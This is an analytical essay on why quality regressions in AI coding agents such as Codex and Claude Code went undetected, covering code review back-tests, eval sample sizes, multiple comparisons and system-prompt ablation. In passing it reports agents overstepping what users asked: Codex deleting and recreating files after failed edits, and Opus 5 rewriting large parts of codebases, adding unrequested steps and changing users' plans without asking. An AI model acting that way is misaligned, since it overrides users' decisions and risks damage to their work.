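OpenAI had faced a similar problem half a year earlier with Codex, its coding agent. Complaints increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report, states that neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had shown any immediate evidence of a decline, but OpenAI investigated the complaints anyway.

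One measure was to have all OpenAI employees, not just the Codex team, use the same setup as external users until the company considered the investigation resolved. This went further than Anthropic's later promise because it covered every employee and the whole path from the user's request to the hardware, but it was temporary. To reduce the number of possible causes, the team also removed more than 60 feature flags and began removing 80 more.

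OpenAI did not find one large cause. It found several small ones:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI took it out of service.
- Codex summarizes a long conversation when it runs out of room, and its performance fell with each summary in a session. More sessions were reaching that point.
- A bug in how Codex picks its next words made it switch languages in the middle of an answer. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
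- When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could go wrong if something interrupted it in between.

The report credits these findings to users' feedback, evals and statistical analysis, not to employees' experience with the customer setup. That isn't surprising, as the report appeared only a week after OpenAI announced its plan. The shared setup was probably more useful for ruling things out. OpenAI also improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it, which more directly addresses the difficulty of reproducing a fault. It later assigned the investigation to a permanent team.

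At least one serious fault went unnoticed even with a shared setup. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch (2026) traced it to a security precaution in the release builds of Codex. At startup, Codex deleted the settings that tell other programs where to find certain software libraries. Programs that Codex ran could fail to find their fast math or graphics-card libraries and use slower methods without warning. In one test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71.

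The first affected release came out on 1 October 2025, so the fault was present throughout OpenAI's investigation. On 8 January 2026, Johnzfitch reported it with steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In the note with the fix, OpenAI confirmed that the deletion could cause "significant performance issues" and said the precaution was not a response to any known security problem.

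Developers using a development build could not have seen this fault, because the precaution existed only in release builds. An earlier crash in the same startup code had also appeared in a release build but not in a development build, according to the note with OpenAI's fix. Even a release build did not always expose the missing libraries, because the slowdown occurred only on computers with particular library arrangements. An employee whose libraries were arranged differently could have used the customers' version of Codex for months without noticing anything.

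## Automated code review with wider context

According to Anthropic, the change that contained the caching bug passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification before it reached customers. The company therefore promised to improve Code Review, the tool that uses Claude to look for bugs in pull requests, and to ship the improved version to customers. It also promised to let the tool read additional repositories during a review.

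Code Review was already in wide use when the caching bug got through review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 launch post, says the company ran it on nearly every pull request. Code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and reviewers were only skimming many pull requests. With the tool, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Code Review very probably checked the caching change too and missed the bug.

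### Why the checks missed the caching bug

The bug made Claude Code repeatedly send an instruction to clear old reasoning, when it should have sent the instruction only once. Anthropic located the bug in the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API, and extended thinking, which produces that reasoning.

A pull request reviewer sees the diff, the lines added and removed, and can open other files in the same repository. Claude Code's repository, as Wang notes, is separate from the monorepo that many Anthropic projects share, and it presumably doesn't contain the API's code. A reviewer would have seen a flag and a documented API setting. To recognize the damage, the reviewer also had to know that the API clears reasoning on each request that carries the setting, that a message sent during a tool call starts a new turn, and that every clearing causes a cache miss. A careful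 reviewer might have noticed that nothing switched the flag off again, but could have thought this was harmless without knowing how the API handles the setting.

The tests had a different weakness. A unit test checks one small piece of code in isolation. For this change, it might move the clock forward by an hour and check that the next request includes the API instruction to clear old thinking. That test would pass, because the bug appears only in the second request after the pause. A test would catch the bug only if its author thought to check that second request.

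An end-to-end test runs the whole program the way a user would. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends this type above all others because the whole feature either works or doesn't, so a broken feature is unlikely to pass. This reasoning fits an online shop's checkout better than it fits Claude Code, which kept editing files and running commands despite the bug. An end-to-end test would have caught the bug only if it included an hour's pause, real or simulated, followed by a task that goes wrong when the model loses its earlier reasoning.

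Two other types of test that Osmani describes would have suited this bug better. A property test checks a rule that must always hold against thousands of generated inputs. The rule here could be that Claude Code asks for clearing at most once after each long pause, and the inputs could be conversations with random pauses. A differential test runs the old and new versions on the same input and compares the results. Here the versions would have differed in every request after the pause, when they should have differed in only one. Neither test needs the API's source code, because the repeated instruction is visible in the requests that Claude Code sends. Either test was therefore a possible remedy besides letting the reviewer read more repositories.

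### The back-test with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6

A back-test runs a tool on an old case whose outcome is known. During its investigation, Anthropic ran Code Review again on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. With the repositories it needed for complete context, Opus 4.7 found the bug. Opus 4.6 didn't. The most natural reading is that both models had the same repositories, which leaves half of the obvious comparison unreported:

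| Model | With Claude Code's repository only | With all the necessary repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Missed the bug |
| Opus 4.7 | Not reported | Found the bug |

Wider context was not enough by itself, since Opus 4.6 had it and still missed the bug. It was also unnecessary if Opus 4.7 would have found the bug with only one repository, because the better model alone would then explain the result. The automated reviews in March missed the bug, but they don't settle the question, because Anthropic hasn't said which model they used and it released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug shipped.

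Anthropic also didn't report how many times it ran the test. The same model can find a bug in one run and miss it in the next. If an older and a newer model each find the bug half the time, and each is run once, there is a 25% chance that only the newer one finds it.

Hindsight also made the task easier, because the people who set up the back-test knew which pull requests were faulty and which repositories mattered. In an ordinary review nobody knows this, so the author has to name the related repositories or the reviewer has to search for them. An author who hasn't realized that a change depends on the API's behavior is unlikely to name the API's repository.

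The largest gap is the missing false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that objected to every pull request would also have passed this test. The one early figure for Code Review in general is that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, according to daily.dev's *Code Review for Claude Code*, a summary of the launch announcement. On large pull requests, 84% of reviews produced findings, 7.5 on average. But the 1% figure leaves out any wrong comments that engineers ignored instead of marking, and it predates the promised wider context.

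More context could well raise the number of distracting findings, since a reviewer that reads more code will also find more old problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer on the Claude Code team that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. At Anthropic's volume, even rare false alarms take up a lot of time. Its monorepo received more than 30,000 changes a day in September, so one false but serious-looking finding per hundred changes would mean more than 300 a day.

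The back-test is a good reason to build the feature, but it is weak evidence of how many future bugs the feature will catch. Even a perfect bug finder would have stopped only one of the spring's three faults, because the other two, the lower default effort and the length limit, worked as intended and contained no coding mistakes to find.

### What customers have received

The customer version of Code Review works much like the internal one. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their findings against what the code does. The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

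Anthropic has improved Code Review since April. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Code Review* warned that a failed review would not restart automatically, but by 24 October the tool retried some interrupted reviews. On 31 October, customers got a chart of findings by severity. The 24 October documentation still called the tool a research preview, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), published on 23 November, describes it as generally available, so it left the preview stage between those dates. By 23 November, customers could also choose Quick, Standard or Deep reviews for each repository.

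In a broad sense, Anthropic kept its promise to ship an improved tool. It is harder to say whether customers have the specific improvements it made internally after the postmortem, because Anthropic didn't name any when it made the promise.

There is less evidence of support for additional repositories. The October documentation explains how to choose which repositories Code Review checks and how to give it instructions, but it lists no setting for supplying a second repository as context. The changelog for 30 October to 10 November (Anthropic, 2026) has two entries on Code Review, one on the severity chart and one on a change to how organizations disconnect from GitHub. Anthropic wrote in April that it was "landing support" for additional repositories but did not say for whom, so its own engineers may have had the feature for months, though outsiders can't check this. By comparison, GitHub's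 *Copilot code review* (2026) listed cross-repository context among the new features of GitHub's own AI reviewer on 17 November.

For a customer whose app is in one repository and whose server is in another, this gap is much like the one in March. REVIEW.md, a file of review instructions that the customer keeps in the repository, is a partial substitute. A developer could write there that the server applies a certain setting to every request separately, and the agents that look for bugs would receive this with each review. But this only works for facts that someone already knows are important. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) also points out that the `/code-review` command, which developers run on their own machines before opening a pull request, does not read the file.

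### The path of a change in October 2026

Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, and the team has rebuilt its review process around that. The post of 15 October by Wang and two colleagues describes these stages for a typical change:

1. **Before the pull request.** Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent then reviews the diff in a fresh context. It hasn't seen the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, so it is less likely to share that agent's assumptions.
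2. **Required checks.** A server checks the code's style and data types, runs tests on several platforms, and builds and packages the program. A failure blocks the merge. This stage is called continuous integration, or CI.
3. **Claude's code review.** Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents, the verifiers, vote on each finding, and the process ranks the surviving findings by severity.
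4. **Security review.** Claude makes a separate pass for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. **Risk-based approval.** A classifier reads the change and determines whether no person, one person or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person.
6. **Merge queue.** The required checks run again with the change applied to the latest version of the main code. Two changes can pass separately and fail together, for example if one renames a function and the other adds a call to the old name.

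After the merge, feature flags and release channels limit how many people a fault reaches, and the team can undo the change.

The stated goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without more reverts or incidents. To measure the time people spend, the team tracks how many human approvals and comments a pull request needs and how long it waits for a person. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing to repairing.

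Code Review's findings carry more weight inside Anthropic than they did in the October version for customers, which always reported a neutral result to GitHub and so never blocked a merge by itself. Customers who wanted it to block merges had to write their own script that read the number of serious findings. Claude Ship, the November beta product, brings customers closer to Anthropic's process. One of its agents, Claude Approvals, applies a policy that the team keeps in a file. The policy can allow it to approve routine changes and require a person for others. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) recounts an example from Anthropic in which a customer had misunderstood a page of documentation. Claude opened a pull request to correct the page, Code Review found nothing that should block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude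 Approvals and merged the same evening.

Changes like that one need little attention. The classifier has a harder task with changes that look routine but aren't. The caching change may have been one of these, since it was a small saving for a rare situation. Wu told Willison that code owners, people responsible for a particular area, still review all changes to the most critical parts of Claude Code by hand. The system prompt also has a code owner. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) says that changes to billing, the updater and the CI files always need a person's approval, and that an agent's approval never counts as one.

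Wu also said the team came to trust the tool over more than six months. At first people reviewed everything. The team stopped requiring human review for certain files once Code Review was catching "100% of the issues there". That figure can only include issues that somebody found, so until April a count like this would not have included the caching bug.

### Reviewers that share a model

A vote among several agents should remove many false findings. If five verifiers each judge a finding correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, the same as a single verifier. Voting also can't recover a bug that none of the searching agents noticed.

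The critic paddo objects that every reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, so the reviewers are likely to share blind spots. In paddo's tests on changes from a real codebase, Opus failed the same two checks in all four runs on one change, while a Gemini model passed them every time. Over five weeks of work, paddo also logged 51 reviews in which a model from another company checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of those reviews, the other model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one, such as a refund that the program counted twice.

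These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. The Claude reviews ran only at medium effort, some of the code changed between the two reviews, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. No control group had Claude review the same changes a second time, so part of the benefit may have come from reviewing twice rather than from using a different model.

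Still, the objection applies to the caching bug. A second agent with a fresh context, a round of voting and repeated tests add little protection if they all rely on the same repository and lack the same fact about the API. Extra layers help most when they use different information or reasoning. Additional repositories would provide different information, and a different model might provide different reasoning.

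More rounds of review are not always better. One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

### Turning incidents into test cases

The April back-test was a single experiment, but by July the team was routinely doing something similar. After an incident, the team looks for the pull requests that caused it and works out how to change Code Review to catch them. Wu told Willison that the team then adds those pull requests to an eval set, so that later changes to Code Review don't make it miss them again.

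For each case, the reviewer gets the faulty pull request as it stood before the merge, and the eval records whether the reviewer reports the fault. As paddo describes the October version, the team keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the score. New models go through the same kind of test. The team ran the whole set before replacing Opus 4.8 with the newer Fable, to make sure that Fable was strictly better.

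This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, and it fixes one defect of the April back-test, because a reviewer has to do well on many bugs instead of one. A few difficulties remain:

- The set needs sound pull requests too. If it contains only faulty ones, a reviewer can raise its score by complaining more.
- Small differences may be chance. In a set of 40 cases, one additional catch raises the score by 2.5 percentage points, and the same reviewer might miss that case in the next run.
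- Models may already know the answer. Anthropic has published a description of the caching bug, and a model that read it during training could recognize the fault without having become better at reviewing. Opus 4.7 had no such advantage in April, since its release came a week before the postmortem.
- A fault enters the set only after someone has traced it to a pull request.

The last point matters most for quality. The caching bug suits such a set well because Anthropic eventually found the code that caused it. If the team never found the cause of a decline, it would have no case to add, and the reviewer's score would not drop.

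### Why reverts can fall while quality declines

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang gives no absolute numbers for either.

The share of merged pull requests that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. Suppose the team reverted 5% of 1,000 merged pull requests in June and 3% of 2,000 in September. Reverts would rise from 50 to 60, and users notice the number of faults more than the share.

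It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to Code Review. Anthropic calls Claude's review one layer of a broader process. Newer models wrote much of the code in those months, and agents may have split their work into smaller pull requests, each of which is less likely to need a revert. If the share covers all pull requests merged in September, it may rise later. A change merged on 30 September had been in use for only 15 days when the post appeared. The caching bug lasted that long, and the lower default effort lasted more than twice as long.

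More importantly, a revert happens only after someone notices that the product has become worse, traces the problem to a particular change, and chooses to undo that change instead of fixing it with a new one. In the spring, Anthropic had trouble with the tracing. For weeks, users complained about changes that any statistic based on reverts would have counted as successful merges.

The three causes would hardly have changed the reverted share, even after Anthropic had found them all. Anthropic removed the length limit, which probably counts as a revert. It may have fixed the caching bug with a new pull request, which wouldn't count, and the return to the old default could count either way. Even if all three fixes counted, they would raise the share only from 5% to 5.3% with the invented June figures above, although many users had a worse product for weeks.

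The team also tracks its incident rate, which would include a fault as serious as the caching bug once someone had recognized it. Neither figure measures how well Claude Code does its work. Anthropic's training page *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that people leave bug-finding to the automated reviewers and consider whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. Judging the risk of the length limit would still have required a measurement, because only the broader evals revealed it.

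## Testing every change to the system prompt

Anthropic tested the length limit on Claude's text before releasing it, but found the harm only after the release, when it ran a broader set of evals. Running the original tests more often would probably not have helped, because detecting the harm depended on which kinds of work the tests covered and how small a drop in quality they could detect.

### How the line passed its tests

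Anthropic hasn't named the evals it ran before the release, but limited coverage is one of a few explanations that fit what it has published. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude Code's evals began with narrow areas such as concision and file edits and only later covered more complex behavior such as over-engineering. A line that makes Claude write less would probably have scored well on the concision eval, one of the team's oldest.

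The tasks may also have been too easy. Anthropic distinguishes capability evals, which contain tasks the agent struggles with, from regression evals, which contain tasks it already handles and should pass nearly every time. The company says Opus 4.7's long output helps on hard problems, so cutting it short would do the least damage on the tasks in a regression eval.

The evals may instead have covered the right work but contained too few tasks. The team tested for several weeks, but we can infer little from that about how many tasks it ran.

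Anthropic wrote that the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes. If the team tested the line before those changes were added, the results may have been correct at the time.

The later ablations showed a 3% drop on one eval for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't name the eval or say how many tasks it had, how large the margin of error was, or how many evals and lines Anthropic tested. It also gave no result for Sonnet 4.6, which had received the line too.

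It is also unclear whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points. If Claude solved 80% of the tasks without the line, a drop of three points would leave 77%, and a relative drop of 3% would leave 77.6%. If it solved 50%, the relative drop would be only 1.5 points. Either way, users can see failures rise by more than 3%. Going from 80% to 77%, for example, raises the number of failed tasks from 20 in 100 to 23, a 15% increase.

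### The promised procedure

In April Anthropic promised four controls on prompt changes without putting them in order. A change would most naturally pass through them like this:

1. **Review.** The author proposes new wording, and a reviewer examines it with the new tooling, which Anthropic hasn't described.
2. **Restriction to one model.** If the wording addresses a quirk of one model, Claude Code sends it only to that model.
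3. **Evals.** The team runs a broad suite separately for each model that will receive the change.
4. **Ablation.** The team continues to test single lines, including those that have been in the prompt for a long time.

The restriction would have spared users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the length limit, but not users of Opus 4.7, a model whose score also fell. It also relies on guidance in a CLAUDE.md file, which the author of a change can overlook. An automatic check would be more reliable. It could assemble the prompt for every model before and after a change and list the models whose text differs.

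The evals in step 3 would have caught the length limit only if they had included enough tasks of the right kind.

### How many tasks it takes to see three points

Suppose a team wants to tell a pass rate of 80% from one of 77%. It accepts a false alarm for 5% of harmless changes (the significance level) and wants to catch a real drop of this size 80% of the time (the power). If each version attempts its own random selection of tasks, the number of runs per version is

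*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

Giving both versions the same tasks makes the test much cheaper. Some tasks are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, and a paired comparison removes this variation. Only the tasks on which the versions disagree carry information. If they disagree on 10% of tasks, the team needs

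*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870.

In such a test, the two versions would get different results on about 87 tasks. The new version would fail about 57 that the old one passes and pass about 30 that the old one fails.

| Tasks per version | Smallest drop from 80% found with 80% power, separate tasks | The same with paired tasks and 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 points | 8.5 points |
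| 300 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 870 | 5.6 points | 3 points |
| 2,900 | 3 points | 1.6 points |

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, since early changes tend to have large effects, and notes that mature agents may need larger evals. Claude Code was a mature agent in April. If the old and new versions got different results on 10% of 50 tasks, they would differ on only five. Even if the new version lost all five, a split that uneven in either direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time when neither version is better, so the result would not be significant at the 5% level.

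None of this was new to Anthropic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide written there, recommends paired comparisons and calculates that a new eval should contain at least 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference. It also warns about related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Coding evals can have the same problem because tasks from the same project are not independent.

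### Repeated runs and equal machines

The assumed 10% disagreement may be too low, because an agent often gets different results from the same prompt on the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The best and worst runs of the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Results still varied at temperature zero, the setting at which the model picks its words least randomly.

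In one of their examples, two runs on a task from the Django web framework were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. Any edit to a system prompt can make runs diverge like this, so some tasks will go from passing to failing and others from failing to passing, even if the edit is harmless on average.

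Repeating each task reduces this noise. At the typical variation Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a three-point change takes 4 runs of the whole benchmark per version, or 2,000 attempts. A two-point change takes 9 runs per version, and a one-point change takes 36. However, this only compares the versions on those 500 tasks and doesn't show whether the result holds for other work.

Miller's formula accounts for noise from both the choice of tasks and the randomness of each attempt. With the guide's illustrative values, detecting a three-point difference takes about 3,900 tasks with one attempt each, or about 1,260 tasks with ten attempts each, for a total of 12,600 attempts. Repeating tasks therefore reduces the number needed but takes more computing time, which can be worthwhile when people have to write each task and check its grading. Results from one model under two prompts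 should match more often than results from the two different models in Miller's example, so testing a prompt change probably requires fewer tasks and attempts than these figures.

The machines used to run an eval also affect its score. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment that kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the score was six points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits. In one task, some models begin by installing large data science packages, and with little memory the installation crashes before they try to solve the task. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

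Segato recommends skepticism toward leaderboard differences below three points unless the setups are documented and matched. The drop from the length limit was also about three points. A company testing its own prompt can avoid most setup differences by running both versions at the same time on the same kind of machine. Comparing a new prompt with last month's score would be much less reliable, especially since pass rates also seemed to vary with the time of day.

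A three-point effect is small relative to the usual precision of public benchmark results. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the model Fable 5 scored 83.1% ± 2.0 in Claude Code and 80.4% ± 2.3 in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Replacing the entire harness moved the score by 2.7 points, within the combined margin of error. An eval of that precision could easily miss the effect of one line of the system prompt.

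### False alarms when there are many evals

A broader suite is more likely to include the kind of work that a change harms, but it also produces more false alarms. If a change has no real effect and is tested on 20 independent evals at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That includes false improvements, and the chance of at least one false drop is about 40%.

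A team that ablates 50 lines of a system prompt one at a time on 20 evals makes 1,000 comparisons, and should expect about 25 false drops even if no line matters. Outsiders can't tell how surprising a single 3% drop was without knowing how many lines and evals Anthropic tested.

Both models' scores dropped on the same eval, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but how much less likely depends on the missing numbers. Suppose each result was significant by itself and the two models' errors were independent. If the team tested only the length limit on 20 evals, both models would show a false drop on the same eval about 1% of the time. If it tested 50 lines, at least one such coincidence would occur almost half the time.

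Anthropic was still right to remove the line at once, because customers were getting worse code if the drop was real. If it was a false alarm, removing the line only meant some longer answers until the team found another way to shorten them. Weak evidence is enough for a decision that is easy to reverse, but a team needs stronger evidence to learn what a line does.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. The software package *evalci* (2026) corrects for all the comparisons a team made, including any it might not have reported. With a simple correction for 20 evals, each eval has to reach a significance level of 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the number of paired tasks needed from 870 to about 1,650.

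Confirming each result on fresh tasks often works better. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 comparisons involve a real drop that the test has an 80% chance of finding. The first round flags about 8 real drops and 25 false ones. The team then repeats those 33 comparisons on tasks it hasn't used before. On average, about 6 of the real drops and fewer than one of the false ones are flagged again. Fresh tasks also give a fairer estimate of the size of a drop, because chance probably exaggerated the drops flagged in the first round a little.

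A team can also check how reliable its test is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. A team could do the same with prompts by running the current prompt against itself. If more than about 5% of these comparisons look significant, the team is underestimating its errors. This is apparently common, since the paper cites a finding that standard errors from typical pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. To check for missed problems, the team could put the length limit back into a test copy of the prompt and see whether the new suite catches it.

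### Lines that work together

Removing one line at a time assumes that each line has its own effect. Anthropic's explanation of the length limit suggests otherwise. Two invented cases show what can go wrong when the prompt contains the length limit and another request for brevity:

| Lines in the prompt | Pass rate if the lines do harm only together | Pass rate if either line does all the harm |
|---|---|---|
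| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| Length limit only | 80% | 77% |
| Other line only | 80% | 77% |
| Both | 77% | 77% |

If the two lines do harm only in combination, testing each one separately against the old prompt shows no drop, and the team ships both. Removing one line at a time from the finished prompt does reveal the problem, but each line then looks responsible for the whole drop, because removing either one reverses it. This fits Anthropic's account well, in which tests before the release showed no regression and later ablations showed a drop.

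Ablation fails if either line alone can cause all the harm. When the team removes one line, the other keeps the pass rate at 77%, so both look harmless. This could easily happen in Claude Code's prompt, where a Reddit user found other requests for brevity after Anthropic had removed the length limit.

A team can't test every combination of 20 lines, because there are more than a million. It could instead switch each line on or off at random in every run. Each line would then be present in about half of the runs, so the same 5,800 runs would give the average effect of all 20 lines. Without pairing, removing the lines one at a time would take about 61,000 runs to reach the same precision. Detecting a three-point interaction between two lines takes about four times as many runs as detecting a three-point average effect, so searching for interactions would still take many runs, even though this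 design reduces the number.

Boris Cherny's team takes the opposite approach, according to *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*, an interview summary in the newsletter The AI Corner. For every new model, the team deletes the whole prompt, watches where the model fails, and puts back only the lines that fix a failure it has seen. This keeps out redundant lines, because each line has to fix a failure in a nearly empty prompt. But it depends on someone noticing the failures, and a three-point drop is hard to notice.

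### Separate prompts and an 80% cut

Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison that by July 2026 Claude Code had a different system prompt for each model, and that any pull request changing a prompt needed approval from that prompt's code owner. Separate prompts directly address April's mistake, because a line written for one model no longer has to apply to the others.

Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the team also removed over 80% of the system prompt for the newest models, such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Older models kept the full version.

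Shihipar gives several reasons. In transcripts of employees' sessions, the team found that the system prompt, the user and other instruction files contradicted each other, so that some requests contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted but had to think more to do so. Examples had helped older models but made newer ones stick too closely to what the examples showed. The team also moved its instructions for code review and verification into skills, files that Claude loads only when it needs them.

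Many of the old rules suited most cases but not all. The prompt used to forbid comments longer than one line, although complicated code sometimes needs them. It now instructs Claude to write code that resembles the surrounding code, including in "comment density, naming, and idiom". Wu described a rule requiring Claude to always verify changes to a user interface, which made little sense when the user only wanted a word replaced. The length limit was similar, since 25 words between tool calls are often enough but not always.

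Anthropic found "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" after the cut. The length limit had also caused no measurable loss before its release, so this result is only as reassuring as the evals behind it. Failing to find a drop doesn't show that there is none. A team has to choose in advance the largest drop it would accept, then run enough tasks to rule out anything worse. If both prompts are tested on the same tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, measuring the difference to within one percentage point either way takes about 3,800 tasks. Anthropic hasn't published the number of tasks, the margin of error or the names of the evals.

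OpenAI also recommends leaner prompts for GPT-5.6, in advice that Willison quotes. In a sample of its internal coding evals, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. An improvement that large would be much easier to detect than a three-point loss.

Separate prompts require more testing. If the team adds the same line to five models' prompts and runs 20 evals on each model, it makes 100 comparisons, and at the 5% significance level at least one false alarm is almost certain. The team can't simply pool the results, because a line can help one model and harm another.

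Outsiders can see when a line appears in or disappears from Claude Code's prompts, because the company Piebald extracts them from each release within minutes and keeps a log of changes, which covered 216 versions by June. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its consumer apps but, as of 2 September, not those of Claude Code (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). Neither source contains eval results, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the promised suite runs on every change.

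### Evals built from complaints

Willison asked Wu whether the team had complete confidence that a change to the system prompt improved results. "We don't have complete confidence," Wu answered, adding that the team does a lot to avoid making performance worse. The team starts with outside evals it trusts and adds a larger internal suite. Both mainly measure capability by giving Claude a complete description of a task and the full codebase, then checking whether it fixes the bug and passes the tests.

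Checking only whether the result is correct misses much of what annoys users. Wu's examples were Claude telling people to go to sleep, and Claude stopping after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue. The team is therefore building behavioral evals, which also measure how Claude acts during the work. It ranks users' complaints by priority and writes an eval for each in turn. Wu said the evals did not yet cover everything.

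This is a change from the spring, when Stella Laurenzo had to use a homemade script to count such interruptions for her audit. A pass rate would not have shown these interruptions if Claude finished the work after the user said yes.

Evals based on complaints can reward the opposite mistake. If an eval only penalizes needless questions, a model that never asks, even when it should, gets the best score. Anthropic recommends testing both the cases where a behavior should occur and those where it shouldn't. For questions, this would mean pairing clear tasks, where Claude should proceed without asking, with ambiguous ones, where a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

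A suite built from complaints about one model may also miss what people will dislike about the next. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, warns against choosing tasks because the current model fails them, since the eval then measures that model's particular weaknesses. It recommends choosing tasks that resemble real use and that people consider hard, and setting some examples aside to check whether an improvement is genuine.

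The consultant Hamel Husain tried the eval-building tool that Anthropic released with this guide. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) writes that Claude proposed an eval before the testers had looked at any conversations, and then combined four different failures into one pass-or-fail score. A team can't tell from such a score which behavior got worse. Husain was still impressed by how many real problems the tool found. The review covers the tool for customers and doesn't show how the Claude Code team builds its own evals.

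### The complaints about Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and complaints began within a week. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that users said the model buried answers in explanation, rewrote large parts of a codebase to fix a small bug, and created more review work than it saved. On 20 August, The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, called Opus 5's writing style the loudest complaint on two Reddit forums. A week later, a rant about the style had 900 upvotes.

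Most of this seems to come from the model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, a guide for developers who use the model in any harness, describes similar behavior. Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier Opus models, narrates its work more, and can add steps that nobody requested. It checks its own work without being told to, so old instructions to verify make it check too much. Lowering the effort setting reduces its thinking but doesn't reliably shorten its replies. In safety tests, Anthropic had also found its answers longer than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

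The harness may have contributed. Anthropic published its account of the 80% cut on the day it released Opus 5, so Claude Code users never worked with Opus 5 under the long prompt. The old prompt limited comments and planning documents, and removing those limits could have made a verbose model more so. An ablation could settle this by running Opus 5 on the same tasks with each prompt and comparing reply length and edit size, but Anthropic hasn't published one. *Focus is the Main Feature*, a user's critique of Claude Code, also attributes the problem to both the model and the tooling, but mainly to the model.

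The complaints don't show that Anthropic skipped its promised evals. Even critics accepted that Opus 5 was more capable. *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?* (Mun logadan, 2026) describes it as better than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but less pleasant to use, because it made assumptions and changed the user's plans without asking. The post speculates that benchmarks encourage this because a good benchmark task contains everything needed to solve it, so a model scores well by making bold, usually correct guesses and gains nothing by stopping to ask.

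Wu's description of the capability evals fits this argument. If Claude always receives a complete task description, asking a good question can't raise its score. The example behavioral eval, about Claude stopping after two of five parts, would also favor a model that asks less, unless the team balanced it with tasks where asking is right. It is not known whether either eval influenced Opus 5. But a suite could contain both and still miss the habit that Mun logadan describes. Tasks with missing information could measure that habit, with a second model playing the user and answering any questions Claude asks.

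Verbosity and over-engineering are harder to explain as gaps in coverage, because Claude Code already had evals for both before Opus 5. Perhaps those evals contained the wrong tasks, or Anthropic saw the results and accepted them in return for better work on hard problems. The prompting guide shows that Anthropic knows about these traits now, but not whether it knew before the release.

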